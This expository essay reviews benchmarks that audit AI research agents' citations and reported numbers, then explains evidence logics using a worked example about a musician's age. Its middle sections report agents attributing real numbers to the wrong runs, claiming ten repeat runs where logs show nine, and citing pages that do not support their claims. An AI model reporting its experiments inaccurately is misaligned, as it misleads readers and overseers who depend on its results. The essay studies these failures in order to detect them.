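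A test of support can reasonably count absent and uncertain facts as failures, since a reader who opens the page can't confirm the sentence in either case. But the headline scores don't show how often a page contradicts the report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which tests how well research agents revise their reports, distinguishes "contradicted" from "insufficient". Its judge, however, reads a small model's summary of each page, which may omit the fact in question. The wording of the PricewaterhouseCoopers test is lenient in one respect, since a page can be "consistent" with a claim without establishing it.

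Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge on a small sample of its verdicts and report no error rate for it. Judge errors alone are unlikely to explain scores this low. If 95% of a model's citations were good and the judge wrongly rejected one good citation in five, the model would still score about 76%. But a strict judge could lower scores a lot when combined with a short excerpt and sentences that the citation was never meant to cover.

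The number of questions is unclear too. A success rate of 83.3% can't come from 130 questions, because 108 successes would give 83.1% and 109 would give 83.8%. All the published success rates fit 30 questions per model. If each model was given 30, Llama 4 Maverick's scores come from nine reports, those of Pixtral Large, another open model, from five, and those of the leading models from 25 to 30 each. Samples of 25 to 30 reports are enough to distinguish Claude Opus 4.5 from GPT-5 Mini, but probably not to rank the models that scored between 45% and 59%.

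Academic researchers have obtained much higher scores. DeepResearch Bench has its own check of whether a cited page supports the claim. Citation accuracy on that check ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Onweller and colleagues tested newer systems, partly on questions from the same benchmark. Newer models are unlikely to have become so much worse at citing, so much of the gap probably comes from how the two tests extract and judge claims, and from the difference between a company's finished research product and a model that a test team has connected to a search tool.

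*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* also reports a less favourable outside result from DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, where the best system reached only 65% on citation quality and 68% on factual accuracy. Together, these results support the claim that research agents often cite pages that don't back their sentences, but not any particular failure rate. The newest models in the PricewaterhouseCoopers audit, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, now have successors.

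### Search depth

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, that an agent could make. Fact Check scores fell sharply as the limit rose, while scores for the link and topic checks stayed at 92% or above. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the published percentages, give the smallest number of judgments that would produce exactly those percentages for all three checks. The true numbers may be larger.

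| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 Fact Check (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 Fact Check (%) | Fewest judgments, GPT-5.4 | Fewest judgments, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 14 | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 | 98 | 39 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 | 135 | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 | 142 | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 | 107 | 47 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 | 43 | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 | 120 | 19 |

The average drop of "approximately 42%" in the paper's abstract is in percentage points: 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude.

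Claude's results probably rest on 40 to 50 judgments at most depths. With 40 judgments at each end of the depth range, the 95% margin of error on its 22-point drop would be about 20 points either way. That figure understates the uncertainty, because sentences from the same report tend to succeed or fail together. GPT-5 Mini, which cited the most in the main test, made 1,272 attributions, or about 42 per report if it wrote 30 reports, so each depth setting may include only one report or a few. GPT-5.4's drop is too large to be explained by chance in which sentences were sampled, but it could still reflect an unlucky choice of questions.

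The main results are also hard to reconcile with the depth results. In the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 48%, higher than its score at any limit of 10 or more in the depth test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% in the main test, lower than its score at any depth. Different questions might explain both discrepancies, but then the choice of questions changes scores by about as much as a good part of the depth effect.

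Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, since an agent that has read more pages has more chances to attach a fact to the wrong one. They note that OpenAI's models cited more than Anthropic's and scored lower, which fits this explanation, although the companies' models differ in many other ways. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) mentions a possible mechanism from another benchmark, DeepHalluBench, where agents favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. Such an agent might keep repeating an early finding while citing pages it read later.

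The audit may also become stricter as reports get deeper. After two tool calls, an agent can do little more than repeat what one or two pages contain. After 150, it can combine information from many pages, but sentences that do this, such as the one about Harrison's age, fail because the audit checks one page at a time. A good researcher writes more such sentences as they read more. A fair test of the overload explanation would judge each sentence against all its cited pages together and keep the claims the same at every depth.

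Another way to find the cause of a mistake is to locate the step where it arises. In many research agents, one model plans, several others search and write notes, and a last one writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare sentences in the report with the plan, the notes and a list of verified addresses. If a note has the right citation and the report has the wrong one, the model that wrote the report made the mistake, and more careful searching wouldn't have prevented it.

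None of these tests checks whether the cited page is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the trustworthiness of the source. The EBU's journalists did consider whether sources were trustworthy, and they objected to an eBay listing cited in an answer about Chinese exports and to satire that Perplexity had used as fact.

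### References that don't exist

A citation to a work that does not exist is a simpler failure and needs a different check. *CiteAudit* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests for such references in scientific writing. Onweller and colleagues cite it as the source for citation hallucination rates of 11% to 57% across commercial models.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by having each write a paragraph on a scientific concept and then supply references. A program looked up each reference in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications, and accepted it if the title matched closely. The score combines the share of references that exist with the number of them, measured against a target of five, so a model can't score well by giving only one real reference. GPT-4o mini, which answered from memory, scored 0.26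 out of 1, and Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, scored 0.45. Models with extra training on scientific papers did worse than the models they were built from, with one 70-billion-parameter model falling from 0.30 to 0.18.

These are small or old models. The check rejects genuine works that CrossRef doesn't list and accepts references with the right title but the wrong authors. It also can't show that a reference is useful, so a model could pass by attaching five famous papers to every paragraph.

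### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Research agents now also run experiments and write papers about them. The source for a number in such a paper is an entry in a log or results file that the agent produced itself, often one entry among thousands. The hard part of checking the number is finding the entry it is supposed to come from.

Searching the files for the number doesn't solve this. Source 1 in the Harrison example contains the number 25, but as the day of the month he was born, so a program that searched for "25" would accept it as proof of his age.

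Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Its detailed verdicts suggest that the failures were milder than the fabrication that commentary on such results tends to allege. Submissions failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, but only 1% of those for results written directly into the code. In typical failures, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine.

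Two of the researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files only as something else, and 6 didn't appear at all. The sample deliberately contained many numbers that were easy to trace. When it is reweighted to represent the papers as a whole, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the numbers are traceable.

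These are some of the 47:

| Number in the paper | Where it occurs in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline run |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run, or a different error measure |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds |

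Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misattribute real numbers and seldom invent them, since 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (81% after reweighting) appear somewhere in the files. This doesn't quite follow, because the annotators labelled a number "wrong source" whenever it appeared in the files only in reference to something else, without needing evidence that the agent had taken it from there. Some of these matches may be coincidences, as the 1.57 seconds seems to be.

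Another of their tests shows how common such coincidences could be. They changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files (72% without bulk data). So if the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, the annotators could have found matches for nearly nine in ten, about as many as they did find. A fidelity of 0.9992 that belongs to the baseline is probably a real mix-up, and there are other examples like it. But the count alone can't distinguish mix-ups from inventions, just as a matching document doesn't show where a chatbot got its answer.

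Their automatic checker works better as a solution to the tracing problem. It first finds every entry that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper (C) with the words in the entry's label and file path (E):

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

If the sentence has nine relevant words and the entry has four, three of which are also in the sentence, their union has ten words. The score is then 3/(√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The checker also scores up to ten decoys, which are nearby values placed in the same sentence. It certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

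One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker matched this to an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487, scored the match 0.38 and certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the number. The annotators agreed with the checker in both cases.

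Simple value matching accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were traceable (92%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%). However, it finds only about a third of the traceable numbers. Most of the numbers it does not certify are traceable, so treating "not certified" as "made up" would usually be wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among the numbers that hadn't been used to tune any method, 51 of the 52 that both Claude and the checker accepted were traceable. The labels are fairly reliable. After the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules, the two annotators agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier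 numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 stayed the same.

The benchmark also includes newer models than the web audits do. This table sets the checker's results for five of the nine agents beside the judge's:

| Agent | Numbers certified (%) | Papers that passed on integrity (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Astra 6 (OpenAI) | 75.6 | 11 |
| Sol 5.6 (OpenAI) | 62.8 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17.3 | 0 |
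| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 13.8 | 4 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 7.8 | 0 |

The checker's percentages come from the submissions it could process, only four of them for Astra 6. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap between OpenAI's agents and the rest to how traceable their numbers are, because the checker found about half of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample both for Sol 5.6 and for the other agents. But the checker's rate must be higher than that across all of Sol's papers. If it certified 63% of Sol's numbers and was right about 92% of those, it found at least 58% of the traceable ones, well above the third that it finds overall. Sol's files may have clearer labels, which would help anyone checking them but wouldn't show that the other agents report more wrong numbers.

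Opus 5.5 is unusual because the judge rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's, yet the checker certified few of its numbers. The judge applies only two or three tracing criteria per paper, so it mainly checks the headline results. Opus 5.5 may report those correctly but make mistakes in the rest, or its sentences may contain too many numbers for the checker to match. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 14 of the uncertified numbers by hand and found that some were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with numbers, while others were not in any file.

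The judge came from OpenAI, whose agents did best, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. Claude also ranked OpenAI's agents first, but it passed 12 of the 30, while the original judge had passed 6. It was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, although the sample is too small to show that it favours them. The two set-ups differed in the software around the judge and the files it could open, so the model may not be the only reason the grades differed.

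To prevent such errors, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into a paper directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them. This would record where each number came from, so a reader could see at once if the agent had picked the wrong entry.

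## Sources that contradict one another: van Benthem and Pacuit's evidence models

A record of where each number came from doesn't show which number to use when two sources disagree. Joining the sources into one text, as ALCE does, creates another problem, because by strict logic a contradictory text entails every claim. *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief* (van Benthem and Pacuit, 2011) keeps the pieces of evidence separate. It models a reasoner, called the agent, who has collected evidence from various sources, some of which may be false and some of which may conflict. The agent can't tell which pieces are reliable, but has nothing else to base beliefs on.

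### Evidence and belief

An evidence model has three parts:

1. a set W of possible worlds;
2. a family E of subsets of W, each standing for one piece of evidence and containing the worlds in which that piece is true;
3. a valuation V, which fixes the worlds in which each basic sentence is true.

There are two restrictions. The empty set is never in E, so a single piece of evidence can't contradict itself. W is always in E, as a trivial piece of evidence that rules nothing out. A piece of evidence is false if it doesn't contain the actual world. (In the general version the evidence can differ from world to world, but van Benthem and Pacuit mostly use this simpler one.)

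The Harrison example needs four worlds, one for each pairing of two birth dates with two release dates:

| World | Harrison's birth | Album's release | His age | True sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | February 1943 | November 1968 | 25 | 1 and 2 |
| b | February 1943 | July 2006 | 63 | 1 and 3 |
| c | February 1940 | November 1968 | 28 | 2 |
| d | February 1940 | July 2006 | 66 | 3 |

World d replaces the earlier world in which Harrison was born in 1981. The pieces of evidence are {a, b} from source 1, {a, c} from source 2, {b, d} from source 3, and W itself.

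The formula □φ means that the agent has evidence for φ. Writing ⟦φ⟧ for the set of worlds in which φ is true, the definition is:

□φ is true if and only if some X in E satisfies X ⊆ ⟦φ⟧.

Source 1 is evidence that Harrison was born in 1943, and source 2 is evidence that the album came out in 1968. Both are true only in world a, and no piece of evidence lies inside {a}. The agent therefore has evidence for each date but not for the two together, and none for the claim that Harrison was 25. That would require combining the two pieces, which the definition of □ doesn't do. Sources 2 and 3 can't be combined at all. Source 2 is evidence for 1968 and source 3 is evidence for 2006, but nothing could be evidence for both, because no world contains both release dates. The agent can thus have evidence for a claim and evidence against it without having evidence for everything.

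Belief takes all the evidence into account. A family of pieces is consistent if its members have at least one world in common, and maximal if adding any other piece from E would make it inconsistent. The agent believes whatever is true throughout the worlds that these families leave open:

Bφ is true if and only if ⋂F ⊆ ⟦φ⟧ for every maximal consistent family F of pieces from E.

In the example there are two such families, because sources 2 and 3 can't belong to the same one:

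| Maximal consistent family | Worlds left open | Harrison's age |
|---|---|---|
| W, source 1, source 2 | {a} | 25 |
| W, source 1, source 3 | {b} | 63 |

Harrison was born in 1943 in both a and b, so the agent believes that he was. He was 25 only in a, so the agent believes neither that he was 25 nor that he wasn't. Source 3 is evidence that he wasn't, since neither of the two birth dates would make him 25 in 2006. The agent believes that he was either 25 or 63.

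The word "every" is essential to the definition of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidential dynamics and justified belief* instead has "there exists" in its formal summary of the logic. With that wording, the agent would believe that Harrison was 25 and also believe that he was 63. Van Benthem and Pacuit mention a notion of this kind, which they call much riskier than their own, and suggest looking for definitions between the two.

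The agent can also reason from a supposition. To find what the agent believes supposing that ψ, we discard the worlds where ψ is false, ignore any evidence that has no worlds left, and apply the definition of belief to the rest. If the agent supposes that the album came out in 1968, it believes that Harrison was 25, and if it supposes that the album came out in 2006, it believes that he was 63. Someone checking a chatbot's answer would learn more from these two results than from a bare "not supported", because they show that the release date needs looking up.

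### Adding, removing and combining evidence

Van Benthem and Pacuit are mainly interested in how beliefs change along with the evidence. They define five operations:

- *Adding* evidence for φ puts ⟦φ⟧ into E, on a par with the other pieces. The claim φ must be true in at least one world.
- *Removing* the evidence for φ deletes every piece that lies inside ⟦φ⟧. The claim φ must be false in at least one world, so that W stays.
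- *Combining* evidence adds every non-empty intersection of existing pieces.
- *Announcing* φ treats it as certain. The worlds in which φ is false disappear, each piece shrinks to the worlds that remain, and pieces with no worlds left drop out.
- *Upgrading* φ adds all the φ-worlds to every piece, and also adds ⟦φ⟧ itself as a piece.

The table applies each operation to the original three sources.

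| Change | Pieces besides W | Worlds left open | Believes born 1943? | Believes aged 25? | Single piece for 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d} | a, b | Yes | No | No |
| Remove evidence for 2006 | {a, b}, {a, c} | a | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add "he was 25" | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d}, {a} | a, b | Yes | No | Yes |
| Combine | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d}, {a}, {b} | a, b | Yes | No | Yes |
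| Announce 1968 | {a} (W is now {a, c}) | a | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upgrade 1968 | {a, c}, {a, b, c} | a, c | No | No | No |

Removing the evidence for 2006 takes away source 3. The agent then believes that Harrison was 25, even though no single piece of evidence supports this. Trying to undo that belief by removing the evidence for it changes nothing, because no piece lies inside {a}. Van Benthem and Pacuit point out that this makes removal much weaker than what theories of belief revision call contraction. Similarly, if every page that states a false claim is deleted, readers may still believe the claim if they can work it out from the remaining pages.

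Adding a source that states Harrison's age outright gives the agent evidence for the claim but no belief in it. Van Benthem and Pacuit's axiom for adding evidence explains why. After φ is added, the agent believes ψ only if ψ follows from φ together with each largest family of evidence compatible with φ, and also from each maximal family incompatible with φ on its own. Sources 1 and 3 form one of these incompatible families, and they still entail that he was 63. The effect of an announcement is simpler to predict, because for plain factual claims the agent believes ψ after φ is announced exactly when it already believed ψ supposing φ.

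Combining evidence never changes what the agent believes, but it ensures that every belief has explicit support. When only sources 1 and 2 are present, the missing page about Harrison's age is therefore no reason to doubt the belief, because combining the two sources provides the support. When source 3 is also present, combining produces {a} and {b}, so the agent has explicit evidence both that he was 25 and that he was 63.

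The upgrade is meant to make one claim the most important piece of evidence, and afterwards the agent does believe that the album appeared in 1968. But the agent also stops believing the undisputed birth date, because the upgrade adds c, where Harrison was born in 1940, to source 1's {a, b}. After any upgrade, the agent believes only what follows from the upgraded claim. Van Benthem and Pacuit note that the operation blurs the distinction between evidence and belief, and they also consider a weaker version that widens the pieces of evidence without adding ⟦φ⟧. Neither version looks like a good way to represent a source that one merely trusts more than the others.

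### Justified belief as a dense open set

Under van Benthem and Pacuit's definition one can calculate what the agent believes, but the definition doesn't single out anything as the agent's reason for believing it. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2022), in *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence*, supply one by building larger units out of the pieces:

1. *Combined evidence* is a non-empty intersection of finitely many pieces.
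2. An *argument* for P is a union of one or more sets of combined evidence, each of which lies inside P.
3. A *justification* for P is an argument for P that has at least one world in common with every set of combined evidence.
4. The agent *believes* P if and only if there is a justification for P.

These are standard notions of topology. The unions of combined evidence, together with the empty set, form a topology on W, whose members are called open sets. An open set is dense if it overlaps every non-empty open set. The agent therefore believes P exactly when P contains a dense open set, meaning that some argument for P is consistent with all the agent's other evidence.

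With all three sources, the combined evidence consists of W, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d}, {a} and {b}. Taking unions adds {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}. A dense set must overlap both {a} and {b}, so it must contain both a and b. The smallest dense open set is therefore {a, b}.

| Claim | Largest open set inside it | Is that set dense? | Does the agent believe the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1943 | {a, b} | Yes | Yes |
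| Released in 1968 | {a, c} | No, it misses {b} | No |
| Aged 25 | {a} | No, it misses {b} | No |
| Not aged 25 | {b, d} | No, it misses {a} | No |

The verdicts match the earlier ones. The agent has an argument, {a}, for the claim that Harrison was 25, but {b} contradicts it. Without source 3, the combined evidence is W, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a}. The set {a} overlaps all of these, so it becomes a justification.

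*Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025) extends the theory to several agents. It states the idea in plain language, saying that rational agents base their beliefs only on "uncontroversial" evidence. In the example, only source 1 is uncontradicted.

Baltag and colleagues prove that the two definitions of belief agree whenever the agent has finitely many pieces of evidence. With infinitely many, they can differ. An infinite family of evidence counts as consistent if the members of any finite selection from it have a world in common. Van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, in *Evidence Logic*, give an example that amounts to infinitely many sources, the nth of which reports that some unknown number is at least n. Any finite selection of these reports can be true together, so they all belong to a single maximal family. But no number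 is large enough to satisfy all of them, so the family leaves no worlds open, and the agent believes everything, including contradictions. This can't happen on the topological definition, because a contradiction is true in no world and the empty set is never dense. Lists of citations are finite, so for them the advantage of the topological definition is that it provides justifications, which identify the part of the evidence that a belief rests on.

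### Knowledge and misleading evidence

A justification can consist of false evidence. Baltag and colleagues therefore define knowledge as correctly justified belief. The agent knows P at the actual world x when some dense open set contains x and lies inside P. They show that this holds exactly when the agent believes P and has combined evidence for P that is true at x.

Neither condition is enough alone. In the actual world, a, sources 1 and 2 are true and together entail that Harrison was 25. An agent who also has source 3 has true evidence that establishes this claim but doesn't believe it, and so doesn't know it.

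For the opposite failure, suppose the actual world is the one from the earlier set where Harrison was born in 1981 and the album came out in 2006, and the agent has only sources 1 and 2. The agent has a justification for believing Harrison was 25, and he was, but both sources are false, so the agent is right by luck. No argument for the claim contains the actual world, so the agent's belief isn't knowledge. Edmund Gettier used cases of this kind in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief is not always knowledge.

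The logic also has a stricter notion, infallible knowledge, which covers only what is true in every world of the model. Baltag and colleagues consider it too narrow for most purposes, since few facts of science or daily life would qualify.

An agent can lose ordinary knowledge by learning something true. Let a be the actual world again and let the agent have all three sources. The agent knows that Harrison was born in 1943, because {a, b} is a dense open set that contains a. The agent then learns that Harrison was not 63 when the album came out, which is true and corresponds to {a, c, d}. Combined with source 3, this leaves only {d}, where he was born in 1940. The set {a, b} doesn't overlap {d}, so it is no longer a justification, and the agent stops believing the birth date. The inference is reasonable, since if the album came out in July 2006 and he wasn't 63, he can't have been born in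 February 1943.

The new statement is true but misleading, because together with a false date it generates further false evidence. Baltag and colleagues' theory requires a justification to survive all new evidence that isn't misleading, but it allows true, misleading evidence to destroy knowledge. It seems too harsh to say, as a stricter theory might, that the agent never knew the birth date just because a true statement could unsettle it. A wrong release date on one page would then keep the agent from knowing something that came from another page and had nothing to do with the album.

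### Weight and authorship

A human reader would probably still accept the birth date in this case. Three of the four pieces of evidence are true in world a, and only two are true in each of b and d, so the obvious conclusion is that source 3 is wrong. The agent can't draw that conclusion because the models don't count pieces of evidence.

*Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2018) does use the evidence to rank worlds by plausibility. One world is at least as plausible as another if every piece of evidence true in the second is also true in the first. With the original three sources, world a therefore ranks above c, and b ranks above d. But a and b are not comparable, because source 2 is true in a but not in b, and source 3 is true in b but not in a. Adding more evidence for one of them wouldn't make them comparable as long as at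 least one piece is true only in the other.

Repetition doesn't help either, because E is a set. A hundred pages that give November 1968 contribute {a, c} once, and a single page that gives 2006 is enough to leave the date undecided. Ignoring the repetition is right if the hundred pages copied the date from each other, but it discards strong confirmation if a hundred people checked the date independently.

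Telling these cases apart requires knowing who wrote what, and van Benthem and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't represent sources directly. They describe one agent who has heard from a single trusted source that exactly one of two claims is true, and another who has heard this from two sources that contradict each other about the circumstances. No formula in the basic language of evidence and belief distinguishes the two situations.

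The missing labels also limit what removal can do. Removal selects evidence by content, so an editor who finds that source 3 is unreliable cannot use it to discard that page as a whole. Removing the evidence for 2006 deletes that date from every page that gives it, including any reputable ones, and leaves whatever else source 3 contains.

How an agent divides a source into pieces can also affect what the agent believes, much as the way an answer is split can affect its FActScore. Suppose source 1 is missing, and source 3 gives both the correct birth date and the wrong release date. An agent who treats the page as one piece of evidence has {b}, which conflicts with source 2 and leaves a, b and c open, so this agent doesn't believe that Harrison was born in 1943. An agent who treats the two dates as separate pieces has {a, b} and {b, d}, and does believe it. Separating the dates lets the agent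 keep the correct one despite the error, but it ignores that a page with one wrong date deserves less trust about the other. The definition of an evidence model leaves this choice to whoever builds the model.

Van Benthem and Pacuit propose adding levels of reliability, for example as a graph that gives some pieces of evidence priority over others. They leave this for later work, along with an explicit treatment of sources and of what agents believe about them.

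Shi, Smets and Velázquez-Quesada (2017), in *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures*, address the problem of weight by adding attacks. If two open sets share no world, at least one of them attacks the other. The attack may go in only one direction, so a stronger argument can defeat a weaker one. An argument that attacks a set also attacks every open set inside it, since a more specific conclusion is at least as open to the attack.

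The agent then selects arguments in rounds. The first round accepts every argument that nothing attacks. Each later round adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, meaning that each of its attackers is attacked by an accepted argument. The process ends when a round adds nothing new. In the infinite case, the accepted arguments are defined by a least fixed point. The agent believes P if an accepted argument lies inside P. Shi and colleagues call this grounded belief.

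Suppose the agent trusts source 2 more than source 3. Let {a, c} and {a} attack {b, d} and {b}, but not the other way round. Nothing except the empty set conflicts with {a, b}, and nothing attacks {a}, so the agent accepts both sets and believes that Harrison was 25. If all attacks go both ways, the stalemate returns, because grounded belief then coincides with belief as Baltag and colleagues define it.

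One-way attacks have the drawback that grounded beliefs are not closed under conjunction, which means that an agent can believe φ and believe ψ without believing "φ and ψ". Shi and colleagues give the example of Tom, who asks his colleagues about a new animal at the zoo. Some tell him it is a penguin, others a pterosaur and others a bat. Two colleagues whom he particularly trusts tell him that it can fly and that it is not a mammal. Tom believes both statements. Of the three candidates, only a pterosaur fits them, but Tom doesn't believe that the animal is a pterosaur.

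Belief based on probability has the same effect, and Shi and colleagues show that it is a special case of their framework. In this case, an argument attacks any conflicting argument that is no more probable than itself, and the agent believes whatever has a probability above one half. Suppose an agent thinks that 1943 and 1968 each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of each other. The chance that both are right is then 49%, so the agent believes each date but not that Harrison was 25.

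Some philosophers would call such an agent irrational. Shi and colleagues reply that the agent reasons perfectly well, since the topology contains every combination of the evidence, and that forming beliefs is a separate process with its own standard. Probability theory supports their view, because a conclusion that depends on two uncertain dates is riskier than either date, and one that depends on ten is riskier still. A checker who accepted each premise separately and then accepted everything that followed from them together would accept many false conclusions.

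Whoever uses the framework must first decide which source to trust, and so which attacks to include. In the Harrison example, the modeller stipulated that source 2 wins. The framework then makes the consequences of trusting one source over another precise. *Logic of Justified Beliefs Based on Argumentation* (2023), a later journal article, uses the same combination of topology and argumentation.

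### Uncertain meanings and perfect reasoners

Evidence models also assume that the agent knows what each piece of evidence means. In *Uncertainty About Evidence*, Bjorndahl and Özgün (2019) drop this assumption. In their models, a piece of evidence e corresponds to a set of worlds I_e(x) that can vary with the actual world x. They distinguish what the evidence in fact entails from what the agent knows it entails. The agent knows only the entailments that hold on every interpretation.

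They illustrate the distinction with a glance at a clock. The viewer can see that the minute hand is somewhere on the right-hand side but is unsure how precise the impression is. In one version of the model, if the time is 15 minutes past the hour, the glance entails that the hand is between 7.5 and 22.5 minutes, which rules out 6 minutes past. If the time is 8 minutes past, the glance entails only that the hand is between 4 and 19 minutes, so 6 is still possible. The viewer can't tell which case is real and so doesn't know that it isn't 6 minutes past. But all the interpretations lie between 0 and 30, so the viewer does know that the hand isn't pointing left.

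A similar problem arises when a page about "George Harrison" doesn't make clear which one it describes. If it describes the musician, its birth date of 1943 rules out worlds c and d, but if it describes a footballer of the same name, it rules out nothing about the musician. An agent who can't tell knows only what holds on both readings, and so doesn't know the musician's birth date.

In Bjorndahl and Özgün's models, the correct interpretation of the evidence always contains the actual world, so an agent can misunderstand evidence but never has false evidence. Source 3 doesn't fit these models because it is clear but wrong, so they don't replace a treatment of conflicting sources.

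The last assumption is that the agent treats logically equivalent claims alike. Such claims are true in the same worlds, so any evidence for one is evidence for the other. Since W is always a piece of evidence, the agent also has evidence for every logical truth and believes all of them. Van Benthem and Pacuit admit that their approach "retains a whiff of epistemic closure and logical omniscience".

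Baltag and colleagues reply that the problem can be fixed by restricting belief to claims that the agent is aware of, or to claims on the same topic as the evidence. They cite a version of their theory by Siemers (2021) that takes the second approach. They think that the genuine cases in which people fail to believe a consequence of their beliefs involve a change of topic. A person may be sure of having hands and still hesitate over "I am not a brain in a vat", because the second claim raises a philosophical question that the first did not. They keep the simple version because the repairs complicate the theory and because the assumption of perfect reasoning causes no trouble in many contexts.

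Another response is to change the underlying logic. In *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic*, Sedlár (2026) targets classical logic, which critics say misrepresents how ordinary people reason. They reject, for example, the principle that an agent with inconsistent beliefs believes everything. Sedlár asks whether the idea of a dense open set still works without classical logic.

In intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that a claim or its negation must hold, the same formula still expresses that φ has a justification. Roughly, it means that there is no world where true evidence excludes the possibility of true evidence for φ. Relevant logic requires the premises of an implication to bear on the conclusion, which blocks the step from a contradiction to an arbitrary claim. The direct translation fails there because negation no longer picks out the worlds in which a claim is not true.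 Sedlár adds an operator for evidence that a claim is not true and proves that a set of axioms captures the resulting logic exactly.

These changes weaken the agent's logic, but the agent still reasons perfectly within it. In the intuitionistic version, for instance, an agent who has a justification for φ also has one for everything that φ implies intuitionistically, however long the proof. Justification logic, by contrast, names each reason and records the steps from one to the next, details that van Benthem and colleagues deliberately leave out.

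## Assertions that carry their reasons: justification logic and a proof-checked system

*A Pragmatic Interpretation of Intuitionistic Propositional Logic* (Dalla Pozza and Garola, 1995) presents a logic that distinguishes propositions from assertions. Its radical formulas express propositions, which are true or false in the usual way, whether or not anyone has a reason for them. Its assertive formulas express assertions, which are never true or false but are justified or unjustified, depending on whether the speaker has good reason to make them.

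The simplest assertive formula is ⊢α, which puts Frege's assertion sign in front of a claim. The sign applies only to whole claims, so ⊢(α → β) asserts a conditional without asserting α, as the Frege point requires. Dalla Pozza and Garola read the sign as "it is asserted that", which leaves out who is speaking and what that person believes.

### Justified when a proof exists

The assertion ⊢α is justified if and only if a proof exists that α is true. Longer formulas join assertions with connectives of their own. The table below gives the rules in the notation of *Extending and Applying a Logic for Pragmatics* (Carrara, Chiffi and De Florio, 2017). The last column translates each formula into the modal logic S4. There, □α means that there is a proof of α, and δ* is the translation of δ.

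| Assertive formula | Justified if and only if | Translation into S4 |
|---|---|---|
| ⊢α | a proof exists that α is true | □α |
| ∼δ | a proof exists that δ is unjustified | □¬δ* |
| δ₁ ∩ δ₂ | δ₁ and δ₂ are both justified | δ₁* ∧ δ₂* |
| δ₁ ∪ δ₂ | at least one of them is justified | δ₁* ∨ δ₂* |
| δ₁ ⊃ δ₂ | a proof exists that δ₂ is justified whenever δ₁ is | □(δ₁* → δ₂*) |

The correctness criterion further requires α to be true whenever ⊢α is justified, but α can be true without ⊢α being justified. Someone who has only source 4, the description of the album cover, can justify neither "Harrison was 25" nor "Harrison was not 25", although one of them is true. The assertion "he was 25 or he was not", ⊢(α ∨ ¬α), is still justified because its content is a tautology. But ⊢α ∪ ⊢¬α is unjustified because it requires a proof of α or a proof of ¬α.

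Intuitionists reject the principle that every claim is true or false, because they identify truth with proof. Dalla Pozza and Garola show that assertions in their system follow intuitionistic logic, while the claims being asserted follow classical logic. One can then accept both intuitionistic logic as a theory of proof and classical logic as a theory of truth.

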